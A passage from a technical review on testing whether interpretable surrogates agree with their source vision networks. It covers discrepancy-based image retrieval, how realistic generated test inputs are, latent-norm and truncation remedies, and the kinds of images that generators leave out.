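Wang and colleagues compared ordinary classifiers, but their method is easy to apply to a surrogate. The distance is computed from just two labels, so the surrogate can be a decision tree, and the students' labeling is unnecessary because fidelity doesn't depend on true labels. The images that both classifiers got right would also be more useful, because a surrogate should name the same object as its source network even when a picture has two correct answers. The 30 most extreme images per pair don't show how often the models differ, though, so a tester has to count disagreements over the whole collection to find out. Wang and colleagues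 also warn that the competition gives only a relative ranking and assumes that the competing models are reasonably good.

Yan (2021), in *Exposing Semantic Segmentation Failures via Maximum Discrepancy Competition*, extended the competition to ten methods that assign a class to every pixel, and added conditions to keep the selected failures varied. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) applies it to reward models, which score language models' answers. The prompts come from a pool, but language models write the answers, so part of each test case is generated.

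### Retrieving more images like each failure

Running two models on billions of images takes a lot of compute, and most of it goes to images on which the models agree. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduces AdaVision, a tool that uses CLIP's encodings of texts and images to search LAION-5B near the failures it has already found.

A user types a topic, such as "stop sign", and AdaVision fetches the images whose CLIP encodings are closest to that of the text. The model under test processes them, and the user marks a few results as passed, failed or off-topic. AdaVision then blends the encodings of up to three on-topic images, preferably failures, into one encoding q_i and moves it toward the encoding q_t of the topic:

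q = [sin((1 − λ)α) / sin α] × q_i + [sin(λα) / sin α] × q_t.

Here α is the angle between the two encodings and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The new query q is the blend of failures at λ = 0 and the topic text at λ = 1. AdaVision fetches the real images nearest to q, and the cycle repeats. A small classifier, retrained after every round, ranks likely failures first, and the language model GPT-3 suggests new topics.

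This is close to a latent search. The query moves through a space of codes toward higher failure, but at each point the tool looks up the nearest existing image instead of generating a new one.

Gao and colleagues had 40 people test strong models for image classification, object detection and captioning, once with the full tool and once with a plain CLIP search. In rounds of 15 to 20 minutes, people found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool. Twelve of the 40 found at least two distinct kinds of failure with it, compared with only one person using the plain search. A commercial detector, for example, missed stop signs partly covered by snow.

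They then checked whether the topics described real weaknesses by collecting new images for each topic and counting failures. The comparison included DOMINO, an automatic method that clusters a model's errors on a validation set and writes a caption for each cluster.

| Where the images came from | Failure rate, ViT-H/14 | Failure rate, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Search for "a photo of" the object | 1.3% | 15.7% |
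| ImageNet validation set | 11.5% | 23.7% |
| DOMINO's topics (two versions) | 7.3–8.6% | 20.4–25.5% |
| AdaVision's topics | 28.5% | 56.9% |

The ImageNet row uses a looser definition of failure, which inflates its numbers. On average, fifty images from the plain search would contain less than one failure of the larger model, while fifty from AdaVision's topics would contain about fourteen.

The failures also extended beyond LAION-5B. After Gao and colleagues fine-tuned the larger model on 600 images from 30 topics, its accuracy rose from 72.6% to 91.2% on new images from those topics and from 76.7% to 90.6% on matching pictures from a Google image search. Its accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 88.4%.

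AdaVision tests one model against human judgement. For a surrogate and its source network, a program could mark failures by comparing the two outputs, so the user would only have to reject off-topic images. Gao and colleagues did not try this. In their table, topics that users found by testing ViT-H/14 alone were even harder for ResNet-50. Images that a source network gets wrong may also fool its surrogate in the same way, so the search should maximize disagreement rather than the source network's errors.

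### Collections from the place of use

The most convincing images to search for disagreements are those the models will actually process. *Page image classifier fine-tuned on century-spanning archives of scanned documents* (2026) describes models that sort scanned pages by content. After comparing accuracy on 5,449 labelled pages, the project ran its best models over all 649,508 unlabelled pages of the archive and measured how often they agreed, which required no further labelling. The models that learned from images alone agreed with one another on more than 90% of pages. Variants of CLIP agreed with them on fewer than 65%, and one pair of CLIP variants agreed on only 19%. The paper suggests that CLIP had fitted the labelled pages too closely, so its test accuracy overstated its performance on the full archive.

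*The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (2025) scores disagreement between object detectors on images from 2,800 street cameras in Bengaluru. Part of the score is the spread in the detectors' counts of each vehicle type, so the score rises when some detectors count several three-wheelers and others count one.

The images that models disagree on most are not always the best ones to label when the aim is to find the most accurate model. Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, compared ways of choosing items to label on 26 tasks, including wildlife photographs, satellite images and tumour slides. Their method, CODA, starts from the models' consensus and picks the item whose label should most reduce uncertainty about which model is best. On more than half of the tasks, it found a model within one percentage point of the best with fewer than 25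 labels. A simpler method, which always labels the item the models disagree on most, did worse than random choice on 14 of the 26 tasks by the paper's measure. A fidelity test avoids this problem because it does not require knowing which model is right.

Real images can also expose differences that the final labels hide. *Representational Difference Explanations* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) visualises how two models internally organise the same photographs, drawn from difficult parts of ImageNet and of iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife pictures. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) measures such differences by counting how many of each image's 50 nearest neighbours are shared between CLIP and two other vision models. Classifiers built on all three models were right for 68.3% of images where the overlap was at least 40%, and for 24.1% where it was below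 10%.

### How quickly rare cases run out

The size of a fixed image collection limits how many disagreements it is likely to contain. If two models disagree on a fraction p of images, a random sample of n images contains n × p disagreements on average, and at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Disagreement rate | Expected in 10,000 images | Chance of at least one in 10,000 | Expected in 168,000 images | Expected in 5.5 billion images |
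|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | almost 100% | 1,680 | 55 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 63% | 17 | 550,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 1.7 | 55,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01 | 1% | 0.17 | 5,500 |

If the surrogate and its source disagree on 1 in a million images, a tester would need about three million images for a 95% chance of seeing at least one disagreement. Billions of images would be enough, but running both models on 5.5 billion would take about two months, even at 1,000 images a second.

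How many disagreements real images supply depends on the surrogate. Craven and Shavlik's decision trees disagreed with their networks on 4% to 14% of test examples, so a few hundred real inputs would be enough to find plenty. The eight pairs of classifiers that Aghababaeyan and colleagues used to test DiffGAN disagreed on between 82 and 1,993 of 10,000 real test images. Balachandran measured disagreement between classifiers before and after routine updates to their final layer. The median rate was 15% after an aggressive compression that halved the rank of the layer's weights, but 0.05% after storing the weights in 4 bits and close to zero after storing them in 8 bits. For a surrogate as close to its source as those 4-bit and 8-bit versions, a test set of 10,000 images may contain a handful of disagreements or none.

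If a random sample of 10,000 real images contains no disagreement, the disagreement rate is below about 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. This bound also limits the gap between the two models' accuracies because, as Balachandran notes, models score the same wherever they agree. A latent search that finds nothing gives no such bound, since it may have missed inputs where the models disagree.

The arithmetic assumes that images are sampled at random, but retrieval can target a rare kind of image. Suppose 1 image in 10,000 shows a stop sign in snow, and two models disagree on 1 in 100 of those and nowhere else. The overall disagreement rate is 1 in a million, but 1,000 retrieved images of snowy stop signs would contain about ten disagreements. To retrieve those images, someone must first think of snow or find one disagreement to search from.

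### What a collection lacks

Even a huge image collection covers some subjects badly. Gao and colleagues say that LAION-5B suits everyday scenes but may not suit medical or satellite images, where CLIP is also likely to work less well. CLIP's searches also get worse as descriptions grow more complicated. A surrogate for a network that reads X-rays could match it on every photograph on the web and still disagree with it on clinical X-rays.

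Image collections also age and can become unavailable. LAION (2024), the nonprofit that compiled LAION-5B, withdrew it in December 2023 after a Stanford researcher found links to suspected child sexual abuse material. The cleaned version, released in August 2024, has 5.5 billion links, requires users to apply for access and contains nothing from after September 2022. Because it stores links rather than pictures, its usable contents shrink as web pages disappear.

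Web images may also overlap with the source network's training data. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) found that a model trained on LAION images was more accurate on test images that resembled its training set. Two models that are both accurate on such images must mostly agree on them, so a collection close to the training data will probably make a surrogate look more faithful than it is on other images.

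Images selected because models fail on them are often unclear to people. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that this kind of selection also picks out wrongly labelled images, and the person who checked the selected images marked 28% of them as unclear. Wrong labels don't affect a comparison of two models' outputs, but unclear images make it harder to describe the kind of image on which the models disagree.

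People who search with generators object to retrieval mainly on the grounds of coverage, since existing collections may not contain the failures that Augustin and colleagues most want to find. In favor of retrieval, Gao and colleagues report that their topics had failure rates orders of magnitude higher than those found by Wiles and colleagues, who generated test images from captions of a model's errors. Gao and colleagues mention this only in passing, however, and not as a controlled comparison.

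The two methods can also work together. Augustin and colleagues used a diffusion model to generate images that suggested failures, then searched LAION-5B for real examples. The generated images provide a search topic that people would otherwise have to think of themselves, and the retrieved images show whether the failure also happens on real photographs.

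## Whether generated disagreement inputs are realistic

People who search latent spaces for disagreements expect to find images that look like real data. Two studies tested this by showing generated images to hundreds of paid assessors, but both measured validity, which is easier to achieve than realism. A digitally altered photograph of a dog can plainly show a dog and still look fake.

### Five tools and 220 assessors

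Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, compared five tools for generating images that a classifier mislabels. DeepXplore and DLFuzz edit pixels. SINVAD changes a latent code one number at a time, and Feature Perturbations changes values in a generator's first layers. DeepJanus turns a digit into a line drawing and moves its control points. The original DeepXplore looks for differences between several classifiers, so Riccio and Tonella modified it to look for errors in one.

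Each tool made 100 misclassified images for MNIST, 100 for SVHN (house numbers cropped from street photographs) and 20 for ImageNet, except that DeepJanus skipped ImageNet because Riccio and Tonella found no good way to turn photographs into drawings. To save computing time, every digit search started from an image of a 5 and every ImageNet search from an image of a pizza. Two crowdsourced workers either named each image's class or marked the image as outside the domain. An image counted as valid if both gave it a class and as invalid if both rejected it. Riccio and Tonella dropped images on which the two workers split.

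In each cell below, the first number is the share of images that people judged valid, and the second is the share of those valid images that still showed the original class.

| Tool | What it changes | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz | Pixels, very slightly | 100% / 99% | 96% / 50% | 100% / 95% |
| DeepXplore | Pixels, more strongly | 81% / 92% | 77% / 79% | 90% / 94% |
| SINVAD | Latent code | 100% / 58% | 90% / 9% | 60% / 83% |
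| Feature Perturbations | Generator's first layers | 99% / 54% | 81% / 46% | 100% / 100% |

DLFuzz, which makes small pixel edits, matched or beat the generator-based tools at producing valid images on every dataset, because its changes are so slight that a person still sees the original real image. DeepXplore did worse, partly because its lighting rule turned some images almost completely white or black. Riccio and Tonella point out that small edits also yield little that is new, since the results stay close to existing images. The comparison left out pixel searches that start from noise, such as the one Golan and colleagues used for controversial stimuli, and these are the most likely to produce static.

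The percentages for house numbers are too high because they omit the images on which the assessors disagreed, which were between a quarter and a third of the total. Out of 100 images per tool, both assessors accepted 67 from SINVAD, 70 from DLFuzz, 61 from Feature Perturbations and 52 from DeepXplore as valid. Some of the assessors' doubt probably comes from the photographs, which are small and often show neighbouring digits. DLFuzz barely changes an image, yet people saw a 5 in only half of its valid house numbers.

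The ImageNet column gives a cleaner comparison of SINVAD and Feature Perturbations, because both used the same type of GAN there. People accepted all 20 images from Feature Perturbations. They agreed on only 10 of SINVAD's 20 and accepted 6 of those. Riccio and Tonella suggest that the difference arises because Feature Perturbations keeps the generator's internal values within the range seen in training and SINVAD does not. The sample is small, at 20 pizza images per tool, but it suggests that validity depends on how a search moves through a generator as well as on which generator it uses.

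### Automatic validity checks

A search can return thousands of disagreements, too many for people to check, so testers have tried to automate the judgement of whether the inputs are realistic. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, train a VAE on the same images as the classifier. A VAE rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the quality of the rebuilt image can serve as a validity score. Dola and colleagues score a set of valid images and a set of a different kind, such as digits and pictures of clothing, and choose the threshold that best separates them. A similar validator, SelfOracle, needs no invalid examples. It fits a curve to the VAE's errors on training images and sets the threshold to reject a chosen share of those images, which was 0.01% in Riccio and Tonella's tests.

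Dola and colleagues' validator classified an average of 42% of the images from three test generators, including DeepXplore and DLFuzz, as invalid. When Riccio and Tonella ran the same validator on DLFuzz's digits, it accepted 37%, while human assessors accepted every digit on which they agreed with one another. The validator could reject a legible digit because of faint noise on a normally black background. The 42% therefore measures how often images differ from the training data rather than how often people fail to recognise them.

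Averaged over the tools and datasets, the two validators agreed with people on 78% of images, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match. A program that accepted every image as valid would have done better, agreeing with people on 96% of the MNIST images, 81% of the SVHN images and 87% of the ImageNet images. SelfOracle, the better validator, agreed with people on 83%, 76% and 87%.

The validators were least useful on images from generators. Across the three datasets, both assessors rejected 26 images made by SINVAD or Feature Perturbations, and each validator accepted all 26. This is unsurprising, because a VAE trained on the same kind of data as the generator has learned similar textures and strokes. On ImageNet, which contains almost every texture, the validators accepted all 80 images tested. Filtering the results of a latent search with such a validator will probably remove few of the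 images that people would reject.

Dola and colleagues also use the VAE during the search, by including the probability it assigns to an image in the objective of a pixel-editing tool. The search then favours images similar to the VAE's training data, but it can still find images that a generator could not produce. The same term could be added to a disagreement objective, though errors in the VAE's probabilities would then affect the search.

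Other automatic scores compare whole sets of images. *TestifAI* (2026) uses one called KID, which measures how far the statistics of a set of altered images differ from those of the originals, and reports that recognisable and unrecognisable inputs can have equal scores. Weissl and colleagues found that a related score, FID, had a rank correlation of 0.82 with people's realism ratings when they varied the learning rate of HyNeA, their diffusion-based tool. Both results can hold, since a score may rank a tool's settings correctly on average without measuring how realistic a single image is.

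A newer option is to question a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text. Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, compared several such models with 69 people on generated images. For images near a classifier's decision boundary, the labels from all but one of the models matched people's labels about as often as people's labels matched one another's. However, choosing a label is easier than recognising that an image shows nothing. Chen and colleagues also warn that general-purpose models are unreliable where labelling takes expert knowledge, as with medical images or closely related species.

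### One search over three generators

Riccio and Tonella's tools used different search methods as well as different generators, which makes it hard to say what caused a good or bad result. Maryam and colleagues ran the same genetic search over a VAE, a GAN and Stable Diffusion. They trained the VAE and GAN on the classifier's training images and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on each dataset, using only images of pizzas and teddy bears for ImageNet.

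For each generator, Maryam and colleagues made 100 starting images and kept those that the classifier labelled correctly. The search makes 25 slightly different copies of a starting code and scores each by

p(intended class) − highest probability of any other class,

which turns negative when the classifier makes a mistake. In every round, the ten codes with the lowest scores survive. The search combines pairs of them by joining the first part of one code to the last part of the other, then adds random noise. It doubles the size of the noise after any round without progress, and it stops at the first mistake or after 250 rounds. Maryam and colleagues ran everything twice, with the initial noise ten times larger in one run than in the other.

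In all, 364 people judged the results, again two per image. This time, an image on which the two disagreed stayed in the total and counted against the generator, so the percentages are lower than Riccio and Tonella's method would give for the same images. The table gives the results for the larger noise.

| Images | VAE: valid | GAN: valid | Diffusion: valid | Label kept (VAE / GAN / diffusion) |
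|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 73 of 99 (74%) | 67 of 96 (70%) | 35 of 87 (40%) | 49% / 63% / 34% |
| SVHN house numbers | 26 of 66 (39%) | 30 of 83 (36%) | 22 of 95 (23%) | 31% / 50% / 18% |
| CIFAR-10 | 12 of 39 (31%) | 22 of 69 (32%) | 54 of 87 (62%) | 33% / 23% / 69% |
| ImageNet teddy bears | 14 of 14 (100%) | 71 of 85 (84%) | 82 of 87 (94%) | 64% / 32% / 56% |
| ImageNet pizzas | 20 of 25 (80%) | 86 of 99 (87%) | 73 of 73 (100%) | 75% / 51% / 86% |

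No generator was best in every case. Stable Diffusion's pizzas were almost always valid (99% with the smaller noise), but its digits were valid only 40% of the time, or 45% with the smaller noise. It was trained on colour photographs, and Maryam and colleagues suggest that tiny grey digits give it little information. The VAE's teddy bears were all valid, but there were only 14 of them, because the classifier did not recognise the other 86 starting images as teddy bears. All three generators had difficulty with house numbers.

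Larger noise did not consistently make images less valid. On CIFAR-10, the share of valid images fell from 53% to 31% for the VAE but hardly changed for Stable Diffusion. For teddy bears, the share rose for all generators.

A valid image may still look artificial, for example if it is clearly a pizza but doesn't look much like a photograph of one. In the small comparison by Weissl and colleagues, people gave the pizzas and teddy bears from this diffusion search (called GIFTbench in that paper) an average realism score of only 0.44.

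The two studies also differ on MNIST. With SINVAD's VAE, Riccio and Tonella got 96 valid digits out of 100, while Maryam and colleagues got 73 out of 99 with a VAE of the same design. The studies used different search methods and different classifiers, and the classifier that Maryam and colleagues attacked was 99.46% accurate. In earlier work, Riccio and Tonella had found that images were more often invalid when they had to fool a better classifier. Similarly, the more closely a surrogate copies its source network, the further a search may have to move to find an input where they disagree, and the more of its results people may reject as invalid.

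### How optimisation leaves the familiar region

A generator produces good images from codes like those it was trained on, but nothing keeps an optimiser near those codes. This is clearest in a diffusion model, whose starting code is a list of random numbers, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The length of such a code, ‖z‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Each squared number averages 1, so d of them sum to about d and the length is about √d. Stable Diffusion's codes have 16,384 numbers, so their lengths are about 128. *StressDream* (2026) shows that the standard deviation of the length approaches 1/√2, or about 0.7, as d grows. Almost every code that Stable Diffusion starts from therefore has a length between 126 and 130, and the codes form a thin shell around the origin.

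Ordinary search moves quickly take a code out of that shell, where lengths are about 128 with a standard deviation of 0.7. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every number raises the length to 128 × √(1 + 0.25), or about 143. That is some 21 standard deviations too long, although no single number in the code looks odd. Averaging two unrelated codes shortens the length to 128/√2, or about 91. Joining part of one code to part of another, as Maryam and colleagues do, leaves the length about right. These changes matter less for a GAN with 100 numbers, because its codes have a length of about 10 and vary by the same 0.7, which is 7% of the length instead of 0.5%.

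Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2023), in *Norm-guided latent space exploration for text-to-image generation*, scaled fixed latent codes for Stable Diffusion to different lengths without changing their direction. The images got worse as the length moved away from 128 in either direction, both by FID and by how often a strong classifier recognised the intended class. Samuel and colleagues attribute this to training, which almost never includes codes of other lengths.

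A search's score can keep improving while the generated input degrades, so the damage may go undetected. *InpaintSLat* (2026) describes a method that optimises starting noise to fill in missing parts of three-dimensional objects. The newly generated parts became more distorted with every additional step, while the parts that the score measured continued to match well. The equivalent in a disagreement search would be two models differing more and more on an increasingly distorted image.

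### Keeping codes where the generator works

The simplest remedy is clamping, which resets any number in the code that goes beyond the lowest or highest value seen in training. Maryam and colleagues clamp every new code and report that preliminary experiments showed this to be essential for validity. But clamping limits each number separately, so with limits of −4 and 4, a code in which every number is 3 is left unchanged, although its length is 384 instead of 128. They did not correct the length, and codes of the wrong length may account for some of Stable Diffusion's invalid digits.

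A second remedy corrects the length after every step. *FMPlug* (2025) uses

z′ = √d × z / ‖z‖,

which keeps the direction of the code and restores its normal length. Wallace and colleagues do nearly the same in DOODL, and they also cap each number in the gradient at 0.001 and add a little fresh noise at each step, to keep the search stable and the images realistic.

A gentler alternative adds a penalty to the objective when the latent code has an unlikely length. *FMPlug* argues that this is too weak because the usual penalty changes only slowly near its minimum, so a search can accept a wrong length in exchange for a better score. *Saving Foundation Flow-Matching Priors for Inverse Problems* (2025) makes the same criticism and confines the code to a thin shell, which allows the small variation in length that real noise has.

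Nearly all codes of d numbers drawn from ordinary noise have a length near √d, but many other codes have that length too. For example, a code of 16,384 ones has a length of exactly 128, yet no random draw would look like that. *Beyond Dataset Distillation* (2026) overlooks this when it argues that a code with a length near √d is very likely to be a sample of ordinary noise. *ORIGEN* (2025) reports that a length penalty did not work for its task of controlling which way objects face, and notes that such a penalty does not directly stop a code from drifting far from its original distribution.

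Stricter methods check more than the length. *InpaintSLat* adds the penalty

λ₁μ² + λ₂(σ − 1)² + λ₃γ² + λ₄(κ − 3)²,

where μ is the mean of the numbers in the code, σ their standard deviation, γ their skewness (how lopsided they are) and κ their kurtosis (how common extreme values are). For ordinary noise these are close to 0, 1, 0 and 3. The penalty catches the code made entirely of ones, because its standard deviation is 0. It would miss ordinary noise sorted from smallest to largest, since sorting changes none of the four statistics. *StressDream* also checks how numbers within a block of the code vary together, which should reveal patterns of that sort.

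For GANs in the StyleGAN family, the usual remedy is truncation, which moves w, the second code that StyleGAN makes from its random input, toward the average of all such codes, w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄), with ψ between 0 and 1.

The factor ψ scales the distance between a latent code and the average code, so ψ = 1 leaves the code unchanged. If one number in the code is 1.2 and its average is 0.2, ψ = 0.6 moves it to 0.8. Smaller values of ψ give more typical and less varied images. The same formula would damage the starting noise of a diffusion model. That noise has an average of zero, so ψ = 0.6 would shrink its length from 128 to 77.

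### How much truncation helps

Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, measured how truncation affects test images. They took images from a StyleGAN, truncated their latent codes by different amounts, and blended each with a code from a rival class. For each image, they searched for the smallest blend that changed the classifier's label. An automatic filter then removed results that differed too much from the starting image, and they collected 25 images that passed for each setting.

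Two assessors who did not know the settings judged whether each image was a valid example of its original class. This test is stricter than the one in the two larger studies because an image that had turned into a clear example of another class failed. Merabishvili and colleagues measured variety as the average LPIPS perceptual distance between pairs of accepted images.

| ψ | MNIST: valid | MNIST: variety | CIFAR-10: valid | CIFAR-10: variety |
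|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no truncation) | 44% | 0.194 | 52% | 0.424 |
| 0.9 | 48% | 0.224 | 52% | 0.404 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 0.215 | 64% | 0.400 |
| 0.7 | 56% | 0.190 | 60% | 0.406 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 0.152 | 68% | 0.383 |
| 0.5 | 68% | 0.143 | 64% | 0.338 |

Truncation at ψ = 0.6 raised the share of valid digits from 44% to 80% and reduced variety by about a fifth. On a third dataset, of small grey clothing images, 92% were valid even without truncation, so there was little room for improvement. Truncation did not make classification errors harder to find. Merabishvili and colleagues needed 455 starting codes to collect 25 digits at ψ = 0.6, compared with 504 without truncation.

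With 25 images per setting, 44% means 11 images and 80% means 20. From sampling error alone, the first figure could be about 24% to 65% and the second 59% to 93%. The truncation value of 0.6 was also the best of several tried, and the gain on CIFAR-10 is only four images. The results suggest that moderate truncation helps with digits, but not that 0.6 is the best setting.

Merabishvili and colleagues also tried lowering ψ separately for each code, only until its image passed the filter. On digits, this needed just 161 starting codes and gave more variety (0.252) than no truncation, with 60% of images valid. On CIFAR-10, it brought no improvement. Chen and colleagues routinely use truncation, at 0.7 for faces and dogs and 0.5 for cars. Truncation narrows the generator's range, which already leaves out some real images.

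### From classifier errors to disagreements

Both large studies and the truncation experiment used inputs that cause errors in a single classifier. There is less evidence about inputs on which two models disagree. In the test of DiffGAN, evaluators rejected up to 29% of the images, but the models were ordinary classifiers. No study has asked people to rate images on which an interpretable surrogate and its source network disagree.

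The two kinds of search may fail in different ways. A search for any changed label may succeed most easily by turning a 5 into a genuine 1, which an accurate classifier then labels correctly. This is probably why only 9% of SINVAD's valid house numbers kept their original class. A clear 1 doesn't help a search for disagreement if both models recognise it. That search is more likely to stop at something between a 5 and a 1, where the models change their answers at different points. Its typical bad result may therefore be an ambiguous image, and people often disagree about how to label those. A tester should report split judgements separately, because dropping them, as Riccio and Tonella did, would improve the apparent results of a disagreement search more than those of a search for errors.

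Whether a generated image keeps its original label matters much less when testing a surrogate, because the source network's answer is the reference. People accepted 67 of SINVAD's 100 house-number images as recognisable, but only about six of those still showed a 5. They accepted 70 of DLFuzz's 100, and about 35 of those still showed a 5. DLFuzz was therefore about six times as productive for finding errors in one classifier. But the two tools supplied almost the same number of recognisable images for comparing a surrogate with its source network, and SINVAD's had moved further from the images it started with.

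Testers still need labels if they want to explain a disagreement by the edit that caused it. For example, they can conclude that a surrogate stops recognising a 5 when its top stroke fades only if people still read the faded image as a 5.

Invalid images are still a problem because someone has to look at each one to find out that it shows nothing. They can also make a test seem more thorough than it was. Dola and colleagues counted how many neurons of a small digit classifier became active on images from DeepXplore. The first 100 valid images activated 69% of the neurons, and adding 100 invalid ones raised the figure to 81%.

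A tester can keep the disagreements on unrecognisable images, but it is better to count them separately, and a sample is enough for that. If a search returns 5,000 disagreements and people recognise the images in 70 of a random 100, then probably between 60% and 79% of all the disagreements, or roughly 3,000 to 3,950, are on recognisable images.

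## What a generator leaves out and what it adds

People who rate generated images can miss both what the generator leaves out and what it adds. They will reject a shapeless digit, but their ratings can't reflect a kind of digit that the generator never draws. They also overlook faint patterns that a network may respond to. When a generator leaves out a kind of image, a latent search misses any disagreements on it between the source network and its surrogate. Artifacts that the generator adds can cause disagreements that would not occur on real photographs.

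### Precision and recall

*On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) describes generators by their precision and recall. Precision is the ability to produce plausible images, measured as the percentage of generated images that fall within the range of real images. Recall is the ability to produce the full variety of real images, measured as the percentage of real images that fall within the generator's range.

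Suppose a collection holds 100 photographs of kitchens, 60 of them empty, 25 with people and 15 with steam or glare. A generator trained on it makes 95 plausible images of empty kitchens and 5 nonsense images. Its precision is 95% and its recall is 60%. If a surrogate matches its source network on every empty kitchen but disagrees with it on 8 of the 25 photographs with people, a latent search will find none of those eight, because the generator makes no images with people. Human validity ratings measure only precision, and truncation raises precision but lowers recall.

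GAN training tends to sacrifice recall. One explanation is that it favours a low reverse KL divergence, which is the sum of g × ln(g/p) over all kinds of image, where g is a kind's share of the generated images and p its share of the real ones. Suppose real images fall equally into two kinds. A generator that draws only one of them has a divergence of 1 × ln(1/0.5) = 0.69. If a generator draws both equally often but a tenth of its output is images with a real probability of one in a million, its divergence is 1.06, higher than that of the generator that omits half of the data. The discriminator may also fail to detect the omission. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* cites a 2017 proof by Arora and colleagues that a discriminator of limited size cannot in general detect missing kinds of image.

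Arora and Zhang proposed a test based on the birthday paradox, the fact that among 23 people two probably share a birthday. The tester draws a batch of random images and looks for near-duplicates. If a generator produces N different images with equal probability, the probability that a batch of s images contains a duplicate is about 1 − e^(−s²/2N). If half of all batches of 200 contain one, N is about 29,000. Real generators produce some images more often than others, which makes duplicates more common, so the true number can be higher than the estimate.

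### Objects that GANs drop

*Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) measured which objects GANs leave out, which counting duplicates does not show. It ran a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to one of 336 object classes, on 10,000 generated and 10,000 real images and compared the area that each class covered. A GAN trained on churches drew too few people, cars and fences. Of the GANs trained on bedrooms, WGAN-GP drew too few beds, curtains and cushions. StyleGAN got those right but still drew too few doors, wardrobes and people. The paper combined the differences into one distance from the real images, which was 428.4 for WGAN-GP and 22.6 for StyleGAN.

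They then examined what happens to a real photograph that contains a missing object. Ideally, one would look for the latent code whose image comes closest to the photograph, but that search fails for deep generators. They therefore kept only the generator's later layers, G_f, and searched for an input r to those layers:

minimise ℓ(G_f(r), x) over r,

where x is the photograph and ℓ measures how different two images look. Any image that the whole generator can produce also comes out of its later layers for some r, so an object that the later layers cannot draw is also beyond the reach of the latent code. In the reconstructions, large human figures and fences did not come out blurred or distorted. They were simply absent, as if they had never been part of the scene.

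These omissions are hard to notice in a latent search. A church without people is a valid image, so neither a person nor an automatic filter would reject it. A tester checking whether a surrogate handles crowds outside churches would find no disagreements and might conclude that it does. A poor search for r could also look like an omission, but the method rebuilt the GAN's own images almost perfectly, so the search was probably not the main cause.

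A generator can leave out much more than a few objects. *Diverse Image Generation via Self-Conditioned GANs* (2020) measured how well GANs could reconstruct 50,000 randomly chosen training images, and an ordinary GAN struggled with most of them. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Medical Image Classification and Regression using Diffusion Autoencoder* (2024), StyleGAN2's reconstructions of fractured vertebrae looked right overall but had mostly lost the fracture cavity. A latent search with that generator could hardly test whether a surrogate responds to the cavity as its source network does. The encoder that supplied the latent codes may be partly responsible, since a diffusion autoencoder came closer to the originals.

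### Lost detail and narrow guidance

Stable Diffusion produces all its images through a VAE decoder, which loses some fine detail. Chambon, Bluethgen and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting Pretrained Vision-Language Foundational Models to Medical Imaging Domains*, encoded and decoded 1,000 real chest X-rays from each of two hospital datasets. A radiologist rated 100 of the reconstructions 4.5 out of 5 on average and found no serious diagnostic errors. But almost all the small printed text had become illegible, and some wires and rib outlines had blurred. If a source network relied partly on printed markers while its surrogate relied on the lungs, the two might disagree on real X-rays but agree on generated ones.

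Repeated passes do much more damage. *Déjà-VAE* (2026) sent 179 images repeatedly through several autoencoders, with each pass starting from an 8-bit image. It measured closeness to the original by PSNR, which drops by 10 when the squared error grows tenfold. With the autoencoder of FLUX.2, a recent diffusion model, PSNR fell from 29.9 after five passes to 15.0 after 25. A search that saves and re-encodes its image in every round would accumulate this damage, so carrying the latent code from one round to the next is better.

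Text-to-image models also lose variety when the guidance scale is high. In *Entropy Rectifying Guidance for Diffusion and Flow Models*, Berrada Ifriqi, Romero-Soriano and colleagues cite several studies in which guidance made the images for a given prompt less varied, and note that very strong guidance oversaturates the colours. But their own method, which steers away from a deliberately weakened version of the model's prediction instead of the prediction for an empty prompt, improved both quality and variety.

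### Gaps shared with the models under test

Even a generator that reproduced its training data perfectly would have the same gaps as that data, and a source network and surrogate trained on the same images would share them. In Eshbaugh's experiment on house prices, the surrogate matched its network much less well for the poorest tenth of incomes, which the network's training data left out. A generator fitted to that data would have produced few such cases, so a search of its latent codes would probably have missed the poorer match.

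Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues found in *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models* that diffusion models reproduce the uneven density of real datasets, so random samples seldom include unusual images. They fitted a normal distribution to each class in a classifier's internal representation, scored images as more unusual the less likely they were under that distribution, and steered the sampler toward high scores. Gentle steering produced new, realistic images of unusual kinds, but strong steering produced bad images, because these also score as unusual. They corrected this by adding a second term, based on a network trained to separate real from synthetic images, that favours images resembling real ones. A tester could add both terms to a disagreement objective to reach rare inputs, but not kinds of input that are absent from the training data.

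DiffGAN's GAN learns only from the test images and altered copies of them. It can combine features in new ways, but apart from those alterations it has no source for features that the test set lacks. Aghababaeyan and colleagues nevertheless argue that searching a GAN's latent space, unlike editing seed images, introduces features that the test set does not contain.

DiffGAN's GAN was tuned by its FID and KID scores to guard against missing modes, but a GAN could score perfectly against the test set and still lack whatever the test set lacks. DiffGAN's thousands of disagreement inputs therefore cover the area around the test set more thoroughly. That is valuable when two classifiers disagree on few test images, but it reveals little about inputs unlike the test set. If a tester had already measured a surrogate's fidelity on that test set, DiffGAN's results would be closer to a more thorough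 version of the same test than to an independent one.

### Traces that generators leave

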